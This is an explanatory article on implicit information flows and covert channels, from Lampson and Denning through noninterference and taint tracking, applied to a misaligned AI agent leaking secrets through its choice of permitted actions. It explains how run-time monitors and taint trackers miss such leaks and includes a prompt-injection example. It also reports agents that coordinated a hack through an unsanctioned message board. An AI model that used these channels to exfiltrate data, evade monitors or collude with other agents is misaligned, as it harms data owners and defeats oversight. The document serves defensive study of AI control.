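# Implicit information flows as an exfiltration channel for a misaligned agent

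## How can an agent reveal a secret without writing it down?

In an implicit information flow, a secret affects what a program does, so an observer can infer the secret from the program's behavior even though the program never copies it. Security researchers have studied these flows in ordinary software since the 1970s, and they know how to prevent some and limit others. The subject now also matters for AI agents, because they read confidential files and then act where outsiders can watch.

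Passwords and file permissions control who may open a file. An agent that needs the file for its work is allowed to open it, and these controls do not restrict where the information goes afterwards. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, found the same gap in the operating systems of the day, where most controls governed immediate access to an object and did not cover the paths its contents could take later.

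### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The software gives the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are external functions such as a web search, a database query or an email. The model responds with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with particular arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the software decides whether to carry out the request, adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model responds with text.

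Whatever the model has read normally stays in the conversation, so a file it opened at the second step can influence its choice at the ninth. Every tool call passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, which gives the defender a place to check for leaks.

### Labels and how they combine

A check requires knowing which data are secret. Denning proposed giving every piece of data a security class, now more often called a label, and writing down which labels may flow into which. The smallest useful version has two labels, low (L) for public data and high (H) for secret data. Information may flow from low to high or stay at its own level, but not from high to low. For example, copying a press release into a secret report is allowed, but copying a line of the report into a press release is not.

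When a computation mixes data, the result needs a label too. It takes the join of the labels that went in, which is the lowest label into which all of the inputs may flow. With two labels and the sign ⊕ for the join, the whole rule is:

L ⊕ L = L, L ⊕ H = H, H ⊕ H = H

A result computed from any secret input is therefore secret. An ordered set is a lattice when any two of its members have a join, or least upper bound, and a greatest lower bound. Denning derived this structure by requiring the flow rules to be consistent. If data may flow from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, then the rules must also permit the direct flow from *a* to *c*. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on the direct flow by sending the data through *b*.

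Most organisations need more than two labels, and a common choice is to label each document with the set of people who may read it. The join is then the intersection of the sets, so only someone who could read both sources may read a text that draws on both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an office assistant that Alex asks to deal with unanswered email. Only Alex and Priya may read a message from Priya that previews the quarterly sales, and only Alex and Marco may read a message from Marco. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not let it answer Marco without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

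Labels can also record integrity, meaning who may have influenced the data. "Untrusted" spreads the same way "secret" does above, so a result that draws on one untrusted web page is itself untrusted. Information-flow control means attaching labels, propagating them through each computation and checking them before anything leaves.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Take a secret that is either 0 or 1. The simplest leak copies it:

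    public := secret

This is an explicit flow, and labels deal with it easily. The value on the right is high, the variable on the left is low, and the check refuses. The next program copies nothing:

    if secret then public := 1 else public := 0

Each assignment stores a constant, and constants are public, but `public` equals `secret` when the program stops. This is an implicit flow. Taint tracking, the kind of information-flow control that follows only explicit flows, would allow both assignments.

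Denning gave a harder case, `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Suppose *b* starts at a nonzero value that the observer knows, such as 5. If *a* is 0, *b* becomes 0. Otherwise *b* stays at 5, and the observer learns that *a* was not 0. Information flows from *a* to *b* whether or not the assignment runs, but a checker that examines only executed statements misses the flow when the assignment doesn't run. The checker must instead judge the conditional as a whole, accepting it only if the rules permit a flow from the condition into every variable that any branch could write. The next section gives the formal property behind this requirement.

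The same contrast applies to agents. Suppose a company's agent prepares a director's morning briefing. It opens a confidential memo that records which of four responses to a takeover offer the board chose: accept, reject, ask for a higher price, or postpone. It may then consult four public websites, for train times, weather, exchange rates and news. The company wrote the four requests in advance, so the agent writes no text and only chooses which to send. An outsider who watches the company's network traffic can tell which sites the agent contacts.

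Because the requests are fixed, the agent cannot leak the decision explicitly by typing it into a search box. It can still choose which site to visit based on the decision. If each decision goes with a different site, an outsider who knows the pattern learns what the board decided from a request that contains no words from the memo. The company would approve any of the four requests on any morning. The harm comes from the link between the memo and the choice of site, which is not visible in any single request.

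An agent can reveal a secret this way without bad intent. If the memo says the board will accept and sign the papers in another city tomorrow, an honest agent has a good reason to look up the trains.

A defender can find the `if` in an ordinary program by reading the source code, but an agent's `if` is somewhere inside the model. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which applies the theory of the 1970s to agents that call tools, also observes that the model's conditional branch is opaque, so a defender can record what the agent read and what it did next but cannot inspect the step between. Many models write out their reasoning, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that this reasoning does not always faithfully represent how the model reached its decision.

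A language model can reveal a secret through its choice among permitted actions. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that one model could recover a secret with four possible values from another model's choice among four faithful summaries of a public report. It did so 95% of the time, against 25% by chance. A later section works out how many bits such a choice can carry.

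### Lampson's confinement problem

People worried about programs that need confidential data but that nobody fully trusts with it long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem with three parties: a customer who has confidential data, a service, which is a program that processes the data for the customer, and the service's owner, who should not learn the data. If the service does its work poorly, the customer can at least see that the outputs are wrong, but a leak will generally leave no sign. The confinement problem is to constrain the service so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the customer who called it.

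Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner. The service could remember the data until its owner calls, write them to a permanent file in the owner's directory, put them in a temporary file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. These four are crude, and a careful operating system can deal with them. The fifth way is to encode data about the customer in the amount of the bill, since the owner must receive a copy to get paid. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and Lampson thought that eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. The last two ways use side effects. The service can signal through whether a file is locked at a given moment, or through how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can detect from the system's performance. The load signal is noisy, but suitable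 coding makes it reliable, though slow.

He sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an outsider can read from. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information to the outsider, and the service abuses them by sending extra information through them. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are "not intended for information transfer at all".

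The briefing agent's choice of website most resembles the bill. The company intends the requests to go out and has restricted their form, but the agent can still leak information through the choices it has left. The terminology has changed since 1973. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) retells the story for agents that learn and reason, and treats the bill as a covert channel. The older distinction between legitimate, storage and covert channels still matters when reading a guarantee, because Denning's model covers legitimate and storage channels but expressly excludes effects such as system load.

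Lampson also discussed remedies. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would be enough, but he already thought it impractical, and it is unworkable for an agent whose job is to call tools. A second remedy is masking, where the caller determines everything that goes into the channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill from a published price list, and the service either accepts the job on those terms or declines it. For the briefing agent, masking would mean contacting the same sites in the same order every morning, whatever the memo says. The company would lose the agent's judgement about which look-ups are useful that day, which may well be why it wanted an agent. If masking is too restrictive, the customer can accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity instead.

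### What an observer can see

How much information leaks depends on who is watching and from where. Costa and colleagues assume that outsiders do not see the exchanges between the software and the model, but may see some tool calls, their arguments and their effects. For example, a search of the public web can show up in a website's visitor statistics. The outsider in the briefing example has several clues.

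| What the observer notices | In the briefing example |
| --- | --- |
| Which action | The agent contacts the train site and not the weather site |
| Whether it acts | On some mornings the agent sends no request |
| Order | The agent contacts all four sites, but trains before weather |
| Size | Requests and replies differ in length, which encryption often leaves visible |
| Timing | The pause before the first request varies |

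The trace is everything of this kind that the observer can see in one run. A morning without requests can reveal information in the same way as Denning's unexecuted assignment. The row on order shows why the company would have to fix the sequence of the four look-ups as well as require them all.

Defences differ in how much of the trace they cover. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length from their model. They also acknowledge that their system restricts direct data flows but not flows through the agent's decisions, so someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer a limited amount of information.

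### Hijacked models and misaligned models

The points so far apply whatever an agent's reason for leaking, but the reason matters a good deal to the defender because the two main threats come in by different routes.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and an otherwise honest model follows them. Microsoft describes a case in which an attacker opens an issue (a public thread for reporting problems) on a public code repository and asks for material from a private one. A coding assistant working for an employee with access to both repositories reads the issue and posts the private material as a public comment. Integrity labels help against this. The issue is labeled untrusted, the agent's context becomes untrusted when the agent reads it, and a rule can forbid public posts from any context that is untrusted and contains private material.

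A misaligned agent is one whose model pursues goals its operators do not want. It can leak a secret without any planted text telling it to. In the briefing example, the memo, the director's request and all four websites could be trustworthy, and the integrity labels would then give no warning. Confidentiality labels still apply, but the model may be looking for ways to leak the secret that they don't block.

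Work on information-flow control for agents has mostly focused on prompt injection. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also assumes that the user, planning model and tools are trusted. These assumptions are sensible for stopping hijackers, but anyone applying the resulting guarantees to a misaligned agent must first check which ones depend on the model being trustworthy.

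Operators have some reason to do that checking now. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

AI control refers to safety measures meant to hold even if the model is misaligned. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) models these measures on computer security and treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has the keys but may not be loyal. Such an insider can also choose what to leak. Schroeder de Witt points out that an agent that reasons about consequences may well have a reason to prefer the most damaging fact in a file, while an ordinary program has none. For someone trading the company's shares, a yes or no on whether the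 board will accept could be worth more than the rest of the memo.

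## What does noninterference demand, and how is it enforced?

Denning's rules specify which programs a checker should reject, but not what an accepted program guarantees. The usual guarantee is noninterference, meaning that changing the secrets changes nothing the observer can see. Because this definition does not depend on how any checker works, researchers can use it to test whether a checker's rules are right.

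### Deleting the secret commands

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference for systems that several people share, such as an operating system. It models the system as a state machine. Users issue commands that change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if nothing G does affects what G′ sees.

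To make this exact, they take any sequence *w* of commands and delete every command that came from G. If P(*w*) is what remains, G does not interfere with G′ when, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in G′,

    output to u after w = output to u after P(w)

Suppose a high user, who has secret documents, shares a printer with a low user, who does not, and anyone may ask how many jobs are waiting. The high user submits a document, the low user asks, and the answer is 1. Without the high user's command it would have been 0, so the high user interferes with the low user, even though the low user never sees the document's contents. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with *u*, the system must keep reporting to *u* that the file does not exist, whatever other users have done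 to it.

The Purdue University lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* list the model's assumptions: the initial state contains nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and users learn only through outputs. A single program that starts with a secret in memory doesn't fit the first assumption, so work on programming languages uses a version of noninterference that compares starting memories instead.

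### Two runs that differ only in the secret

A memory here means the values of all of a program's variables at one moment. Two memories are low-equivalent if every low variable has the same value in both. The high variables may differ in any way. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives the definition in this form: a program satisfies noninterference if, whenever it starts from two low-equivalent memories, it also finishes in two low-equivalent memories, provided that both runs terminate successfully. (A later section deals with what an observer learns when a run does not.) In symbols, with μ and ν for the starting memories and μ′ and ν′ for the final ones:

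    if μ ~L ν then μ′ ~L ν′

The two-branch program from the previous section fails:

    if secret then public := 1 else public := 0

The next program also branches on the secret, but it stores the result in a high variable called `log`:

    if secret then log := 1 else log := 0;
    public := public + 1

Start both programs with `public` at 5 and run each of them twice, changing only the secret.

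| Program | Low result when secret = 0 | Low result when secret = 1 | Low-equivalent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-branch program | public = 0 | public = 1 | No |
| Program with `log` | public = 6 | public = 6 | Yes |

One disagreeing pair is enough to show that the two-branch program violates noninterference. Proving that the other program satisfies it takes more than one agreeing pair, because the definition covers every pair of low-equivalent memories. The proof is that `public` always ends at its starting value plus one, and no high variable appears in that calculation.

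For the briefing agent, the low result is the trace of web requests. Noninterference requires the agent to contact the same sites in the same order on any two mornings that differ only in the board's decision.

The definition assumes that a program run twice from the same memory behaves the same way both times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the definition can then give the wrong result. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, point out that a program which stores a random number in a low variable would fail, although it leaks nothing. Requiring only that the set of possible low results stay the same when the secret changes is too weak, as an example by John McLean, retold by Smith, shows. One thread of a program copies a secret between 1 and 100 into `leak`, another puts a random number from 1 to 100 there, and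 a coin flip decides which goes first. Any number can come out whatever the secret is, but the secret comes out with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200. The stronger property, probabilistic noninterference, requires the probability of every low result to stay the same when the secret changes. An agent that visits the train site on 60% of mornings when the board accepts and on 20% when it rejects would fail this test, even if it sometimes visits every site under every decision.

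### A checker that reads the program

Nobody can test every pair of memories for a program of realistic size, since a single 32-bit secret has over four billion values. Volpano and colleagues instead turned Denning's rules into a type system and proved that every program it accepts satisfies noninterference. A type system is a set of rules that assigns a type to each part of a program based on the smaller parts inside it. For example, an ordinary type system can make a compiler refuse to add a number to a word. In a security type system, the types are labels, and the compiler can check them before the program runs.

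The program-counter label, written *pc*, catches implicit flows by recording how secret the conditions are that brought execution to the current instruction. It is named after the hardware program counter, which holds that instruction's position. The label is low at the top of a program and high inside a branch that depends on a secret.

The rules also need a level for each expression, which is the join of the levels of its variables. A constant such as 1 is low. The symbol ≤ means "may flow to", so L ≤ H holds and H ≤ L does not. The rules below use the notation of Askarov, Hunt and colleagues in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, who write the *pc* explicitly.

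| Command | The checker accepts it under *pc* if |
| --- | --- |
| Assignment: `x := e` | level(e) ⊕ *pc* ≤ level(x) |
| Sequence: `C1; C2` | it accepts both C1 and C2 under *pc* |
| Branch: `if e then C1 else C2` | it accepts both C1 and C2 under *pc* ⊕ level(e) |
| Loop: `while e do C` | it accepts C under *pc* ⊕ level(e) |

The two-branch program fails in four steps:

1. The program starts with *pc* = L.
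2. The condition is `secret`, which has level H. The branch rule therefore checks both assignments under L ⊕ H = H.
3. In `public := 1`, the constant has level L. The assignment rule joins this with the current *pc* and gets L ⊕ H = H.
4. The rule now needs H ≤ level(`public`). Since `public` is low, this means H ≤ L, which is false, and the checker rejects the program. The assignment `public := 0` fails in the same way.

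Without *pc*, the condition in step 3 becomes L ≤ L, which is true. Taint tracking makes this check, so it accepts the program.

The program with `log` passes. The checker examines the assignments to `log` under a high *pc*, and H ≤ H holds. The sequence rule then has it examine the last line under the original low *pc*, because that line runs whichever branch was taken. An agent's run has no clear point where the branch ends. Because the memo stays in the conversation, a checker that followed these rules would keep *pc* high from the moment the agent opened the memo and would refuse every public request after that.

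Volpano and colleagues wrote the rules without a separate *pc*. They give each command a type that limits which variables it may assign to. A command of type "H cmd" assigns only to high variables, while one of type "L cmd" may also assign to low ones. The branch rule requires the condition and both branches to have the same level. A checker may treat a low condition as high, or an H cmd branch as L cmd, but not the reverse in either case. In the two-branch program, the condition is high and the branches are L cmd, so the checker cannot make their levels match.

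The proof that these rules enforce noninterference rests on two lemmas. By Simple Security, an expression with a low type reads only low variables. By Confinement, a command that type-checks under a high *pc* writes to no low variable. When an accepted program runs twice from low-equivalent memories, a low condition has the same value in both runs, so they take the same branch. Any value they store in a low variable comes from a low expression, so it is also the same in both. A high condition may lead the runs into different branches, but by Confinement neither branch changes a low variable. The memories therefore stay low-equivalent to the end.

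Denning had argued for the rules only informally. Later proofs gave every value a security tag at run time and showed that the checker agreed with the tags. Volpano and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the tagging rules are right. Their own theorem is about the ordinary behavior of the language, without tags. It also justifies a rule that looks wrong at first because it allows an implicit flow into a low variable. Under this rule, a program that branches on a secret may create a temporary low variable inside the branches and set it to 1 in one and 0 in the other. This is harmless because the variable disappears at the end of the branch and nothing inside the branch may copy it to a low variable that survives.

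### Why one run cannot settle the matter

Suppose the secret is 1 and a program ends with `public` equal to 1. The program could be the two-branch program or the single line `public := 1`. The variables change in the same way in both cases, but the two-branch program leaks the secret completely, while the single line leaks nothing.

An auditor cannot tell from the log of one run whether an agent's action depended on a secret. For example, a log might show that the briefing agent read a memo containing the board's decision to reject an offer, then contacted the weather site. An agent that checks the weather every morning would produce this log, and so would one that contacts the site only when the board has rejected an offer. The two agents differ only in what they would have done if the memo had been different.

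In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the general account. A trace in their sense records every state of one execution, so it contains more than an outside observer sees. Some security policies are trace properties, which a system satisfies when each of its traces is acceptable on its own. For example, "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, because a single trace with a file read followed by a network write is enough to show a violation. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call this wider kind of policy a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, where each inner set is the complete behavior of one permitted system.

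A deterministic program violates noninterference if two of its traces start with the same low data but look different to the observer. Two logs can therefore be enough to prove that a program leaks. Matching logs can't rule out a leak unless they cover all the secrets or someone reasons about the program itself.

Self-composition is one way to reason about two runs of a program. The verifier appends a copy of the program to the original, renaming every variable in the copy so that `public` becomes `public′` and `secret` becomes `secret′`. The verifier then proves that if each low variable equals its renamed partner at the start of the combined program, it also does at the end, whatever the high variables were. This turns a question about two runs of one program into a question about one run of a longer program, so standard proof methods apply.

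Clarkson and Schneider also explain why an instruction that leaves a choice open is a weak protection. Suppose a specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*, and leaves the choice open. The system's possible outputs are the same whatever *h* is, so it meets the policy that possible outputs must be independent of secrets. A second system that always outputs *h* also meets the specification, but it reveals the bit every time. A company that tells its briefing agent "consult any of these four sites" has written a specification of this kind. If the policy instead requires that an observer see the same behavior whenever the public inputs are the same, ruling out some of the system's options cannot create a leak. Lampson's masking works on that principle.

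### What a run-time monitor misses

A type checker needs the program's source code, whereas a monitor works while the program runs. A monitor suits agents better because it can check each tool call as it comes. It can keep its own *pc* label, raising it when execution enters a branch that depends on a secret and lowering it when the branch ends.

Monitoring works well if every variable keeps the same label throughout. The monitor stops the program before it assigns to a low variable inside a high branch. Any two runs that finish then agree on the low variables, which is all the definition above requires. According to Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, such a monitor gives the same guarantee as the type system and accepts more programs, since it ignores faulty code that never runs.

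Trouble starts when labels change during a run, as they do for a variable that holds public data first and secret data later. An agent's conversation is another example, because its label rises when the agent opens a confidential file. Russo and Sabelfeld give this program, where `secret` is 0 or 1:

    public := 1; temp := 0;
    if secret then temp := 1;
    if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0

Suppose the monitor marks a variable high when the program assigns it a secret value, or any value inside a high branch, and low when the program assigns it public data outside such a branch. After the first line, both `public` and `temp` are low.

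| Step | secret = 1 | secret = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First `if` | The program sets `temp` to 1, and the monitor marks it high | The program skips the assignment, and `temp` stays 0 and low |
| Second `if` | The condition is false, so `public` stays 1 | The condition is true and its label is low, so the monitor lets the program set `public` to 0 |
| End | `public` = 1, marked low | `public` = 0, marked low |

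The final value of `public` equals the secret in both runs, and the monitor flags neither. As in Denning's example, the leak comes from an assignment that did not run. When the secret is 0, the program skips the assignment to `temp`, so the monitor leaves `temp` low. A static checker that lets labels change avoids this problem. Because one branch of the first `if` may write to `temp`, the checker treats `temp` as high from then on, whether or not that branch would run.

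Russo and Sabelfeld call a monitor purely dynamic if it looks neither ahead to later instructions nor aside at the branch not taken. They prove that any such monitor must either miss some leaks or interfere with some harmless programs that a standard static checker with changing labels would accept. Their result also led them to an error in the run-time tagging rules published by Ørbæk, whose proof method Volpano and colleagues had criticized. Monitors that analyse the untaken branch as the program runs can avoid this limit, but they need code that they can read.

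### Stopping the run, or running it twice

Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, call a variable like `temp` partially leaked, meaning that it contains secret information but its label is high in one run and low in another. The no-sensitive-upgrade check from their earlier paper, *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (2009), prevents this without any static analysis. It forbids assignments to a low variable inside a high branch, even if the monitor would mark the variable high at the same moment.

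In Russo and Sabelfeld's program, the check halts execution at `temp := 1` when the secret is 1. When the secret is 0, the program finishes with `public` at 0. Every run that finishes now leaves `public` at 0, but an observer who notices that the check halted the program still learns the secret.

The check also halts programs that leak nothing. Without the last line of the example, nothing public depends on `temp`, but the program still stops whenever the secret is 1. Labeling `temp` high from the start would avoid the upgrade and the halt, but somebody has to foresee which variables will need that label. Running time is less of a concern. Austin and Flanagan attach explicit labels only to values that move between security domains, and on a range of small benchmark programs this ran 30% to 50% faster than labeling every value.

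In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens instead run the whole program once for each security level. With two levels, there is a low copy and a high copy. The low copy receives the real public inputs and a fixed default value in place of each secret input, and the system releases only its public outputs. The high copy receives all the real inputs, and the system releases only its secret outputs. If the default for `secret` is 0, the low copy of the two-branch program always sets `public` to 0. The high copy may compute a 1, but the system discards it. Public outputs can't depend on the secret because the low copy, which produces them, never receives it.

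Devriese and Piessens illustrate this with a script hidden in a webmail page. The script reads the text of the user's email and puts it into the address of an image on another company's server, so the browser sends the text to that server when it fetches the image. Under secure multi-execution, the browser still fetches an image, but the address contains the word "undefined" instead of the email text.

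Devriese and Piessens proved two theorems about secure multi-execution, using a small model language. The first is that every program run this way satisfies noninterference, provided that the low copy always runs first. The second covers programs that were already noninterferent under a definition that also counts failure to terminate as a leak. Whenever such a program terminates under normal execution, secure multi-execution leaves its inputs and outputs unchanged. Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf, in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow*, later found a mistake in one of the original paper's formal security claims and showed that another part of the method gives a stronger guarantee than Devriese and Piessens had proved.

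The most obvious drawback is the extra computation. Running the copies one after another multiplies the running time by the number of levels. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory. A program that mostly waits for input and output can even finish sooner than normal, because the copies wait at the same time. The overhead is acceptable with two levels, but it could be far larger when labels are sets of readers, since ten people form 1,024 possible sets. The method needs a copy only for each level that the program's inputs and outputs use, which may keep the number manageable.

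Enforcement methods that aim to avoid false alarms change the behavior of a leaking program without warning anyone. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that no static or dynamic method can detect violations of noninterference exactly, so these methods modify the program to make it secure by construction. All the known ones build on multi-execution.

Secure multi-execution would run the briefing agent as two copies. The low copy would choose the websites without seeing the memo, and the high copy would read the memo and write the briefing. A web request affects the outside world and also returns a result. For such operations, Devriese and Piessens have the low copy perform the operation once and the high copy wait for the result and reuse it. The outsider then sees only choices made without the memo. But the director may get a briefing without train times on the day the memo calls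 for a journey, because the high copy could not request them.

### What soundness buys, and what it costs

A checker or monitor is sound if every program it lets through has the property it is supposed to guarantee. Smith describes a user who downloads a tax program and types in their private finances. The program has to send billing information back to its vendor, much like the service in Lampson's paper. If the program passes a sound analysis, the billing information does not depend on the user's finances, at least for the outputs that the definition counts. This guarantee holds no matter who wrote the program or why, even if the vendor spent a year looking for a way to hide the data in the bill.

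Soundness comes at the price of refusing harmless programs. Russo and Sabelfeld give this one:

    secret := 0; if secret then public := 1

The first command overwrites the secret, so the program can't leak it. The type system of Volpano and colleagues still rejects the program because it assigns to a low variable under a high condition. A checker that lets labels change would accept it, but would still reject a program that sets `public` to 1 in both branches of a secret condition, unless it also compared what the branches do. Better analysis can accept more secure programs, but Devriese and Piessens note that noninterference is undecidable by static analysis, so any sound checker that always gives an answer must reject some secure programs.

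Noninterference also forbids some systems that people want. The Purdue slides describe a system that combines a secret message with a secret random string, as a stream cipher does, and sends the result to a low user. If the string is truly random, the low user learns nothing about the message, but the system still violates noninterference because what the low user receives changes when the high users' commands are removed.

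Smith reports that secure information flow analysis had little practical impact despite a great deal of research. In ordinary software, a programmer can often resolve a false alarm by rewriting the code, for example by moving a public assignment out of a secret branch. An agent's operator cannot rewrite a branch inside the model and may have to block the action instead.

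## Why does it matter whether the program means to leak?

Everyday security tools mostly ignore implicit flows. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, points out that Perl and Ruby have taint tracking built in, and that TaintDroid uses it to catch phone apps that send a user's location to third parties. Tools that also follow implicit flows are used far less, and researchers have long disagreed about whether they are worth the trouble. They disagree partly because some are thinking of programs whose authors want to protect secret data, while others are thinking of programs whose authors want to leak it.

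### The cost of tracking implicit flows

In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues used a checker with a program-counter label to analyze six Java functions that handle secrets. Three were login methods from a library for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and three were cryptographic functions. The researchers marked data such as passwords and keys as secret and the outputs as public, then reviewed the checker's alarms by hand. They counted an alarm as true only if they could confirm that the program could take the path in question.

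| Function | Alarms | True, explicit flow | True, implicit flow | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password login | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Keyboard-interactive login | 23 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Public-key login | 170 | 0 | 59 | 111 |
| RSA encryption | 218 | 3 | 29 | 186 |
| MD5 hashing | 209 | 4 | 6 | 199 |
| DES encryption | 260 | 10 | 43 | 207 |
| Total | 887 | 17 | 145 | 725 |

About 82% of the alarms were false, and every false alarm concerned an implicit flow. Most of the false alarms came from exceptions, which interrupt a Java program when, for example, it reads past the end of an array. If a program crashes inside a secret branch, anyone who notices the crash learns which branch it took. The checker therefore flags every instruction in such a branch that might fail, unless it can prove the instruction safe. In one stretch of the DES code, it flagged nearly every line. Exceptions that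 Java does not require programmers to handle caused 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. Ordinary conditionals caused only 46, of which 14 were false. The 82% figure therefore mostly reflects how Java handles exceptions, and I would not expect it to carry over to other settings.

Many of the true alarms were also fairly minor. For example, the length of a DES ciphertext depends on the length of the message, which violates noninterference but may not worry anyone. King and colleagues did not try to judge how serious each leak was, but they concluded that checking for implicit flows can be valuable. The login code, for instance, contained no explicit flows, so a taint tracker would have missed 67 real implicit ones.

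Programmers who have to use such a checker find ways to suppress its reports. Civitas, a remote voting system of over 13,000 lines, is written in a language that checks implicit flows. The researchers found 568 places in its code where the programmers had written an empty handler for an unexpected exception. In 429 of these, the programmers had named the exception "imposs", meaning they thought it could never happen.

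In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) asked which kind of tracking would catch known security problems. Of the 56 programs in their sample, 19 let an attacker inject code, 20 could hang on a carefully chosen input, and 7 exposed leftover contents of memory. The other 10 were browser scripts that identify a user's device or collect private details such as which sites the user has visited.

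The study distinguishes implicit flows caused by a branch that ran from "hidden" flows caused by a branch that did not run, as in Denning's skipped assignment. Taint tracking alone caught the problem in all 46 server-side programs. Some of the browser scripts leaked only through branches that ran, so catching them required tracking those flows too. Hidden flows appeared in five programs, and tracking them revealed no problem that the other methods had missed.

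Following implicit flows also had drawbacks. It produced extra reports for five of the server-side programs, all of them false alarms. It also made secret labels spread further, a problem known as label creep. The share of assignments that stored labeled data was 45.4% lower under taint tracking. For the browser scripts, the average number of operations the monitor had to process rose from 5,919 to 19,555.

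These results make a reasonable case for taint tracking in ordinary software, but a weaker one for using it to keep secrets from leaking. In 39 of the 56 programs, the problem was integrity, where the attacker wants to control what reaches a dangerous function. An implicit flow may let the attacker decide whether the function runs, but not what goes into it, so it is often of little use to the attacker. When the problem is confidentiality, whether the function runs may be what the observer wants to know. The browser scripts were the programs for which taint tracking fell short, and they were also the only ones in the sample that the researchers thought might be malicious. Staicu and colleagues caution that flows which are hard to analyse may be more common in malicious code.

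### What taint tracking guarantees

Schoepe and colleagues noticed that taint tracking was in wide use although there was no general account of what property it enforces. Their answer is explicit secrecy. Take one run of a program and write down the assignments and outputs that it executed, in order, leaving out the tests that decided between branches. The result is a list of commands with no branches in it. Call it *f*. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for the *f* of every possible run, finished or not,

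    if μ ~L ν then output of f from μ = output of f from ν

Explicit secrecy is much like noninterference, except that noninterference compares runs of the whole program from both memories and lets each run take its own branches. Under explicit secrecy, both must follow the path of the original run, so the definition doesn't cover anything an observer could learn from which path that was.

Suppose the two-branch program from earlier ends by outputting `public`. When the secret is 1, *f* is `public := 1; output public`, which outputs 1 regardless of the initial memory. When the secret is 0, *f* always outputs 0. Both versions of *f* pass, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy even though its output reveals the secret.

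That program leaks one bit, but a loop can leak as many as the secret contains. The following program copies a secret number between 0 and 7, which takes three binary digits:

    public := 0; i := 0;
    while i < 3 do (
        if bit i of secret = 1 then public := public + 2^i;
        i := i + 1
    );
    output public

If the secret is 5, or 101 in binary, the program adds 1 on the first pass, nothing on the second and 4 on the third. The commands that it executed are

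    public := 0; i := 0;
    public := public + 2^i; i := i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
    public := public + 2^i; i := i + 1;
    output public

The variable `secret` does not appear in this list, which outputs 5 from every memory. The same holds for the other seven secrets, each with its own list. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, yet it outputs the whole secret every time. Replacing 3 with 32 would make it copy a 32-bit secret.

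A taint tracker that accepts this program is working correctly. Schoepe and colleagues proved that the core methods behind several popular trackers enforce explicit secrecy, and the program's loop satisfies that property.

Some programs satisfy noninterference but fail explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy is not simply a weaker version of noninterference. One such program is `if secret = 0 then output secret else output 0`. It always outputs 0, so it leaks nothing, but when the secret is 0 it executes `output secret`, which a taint tracker would flag.

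The same researchers also relate explicit secrecy to a policy that lets a program reveal the result of every test it makes, but nothing else about its secrets. Every program that satisfies explicit secrecy also satisfies this policy. That may be acceptable for a program whose test results are mostly not sensitive, but for an agent it means treating its decisions as public. Costa and colleagues nevertheless chose explicit secrecy for their agent system, for practical reasons discussed in the next section.

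### Honest and hostile authors

Russo, Sabelfeld and Li argued in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (2009) that the field had settled into two extremes. Researchers either tracked every implicit flow, which required complicated mechanisms and caused false alarms, or tracked none, which gave weak guarantees or no guarantees. The paper proposed choosing between these approaches according to whether the code is malicious.

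They observe that implicit flows in nonmalicious code are often harmless because nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently. A login program, for example, has to branch on the password, and each attempt reveals whether a guess was right. If the password is eight random lowercase letters, a wrong guess rules out only one of about 209 billion possibilities. The loop above also branches on a secret, but its author arranged the tests so that a single run reveals the whole secret.

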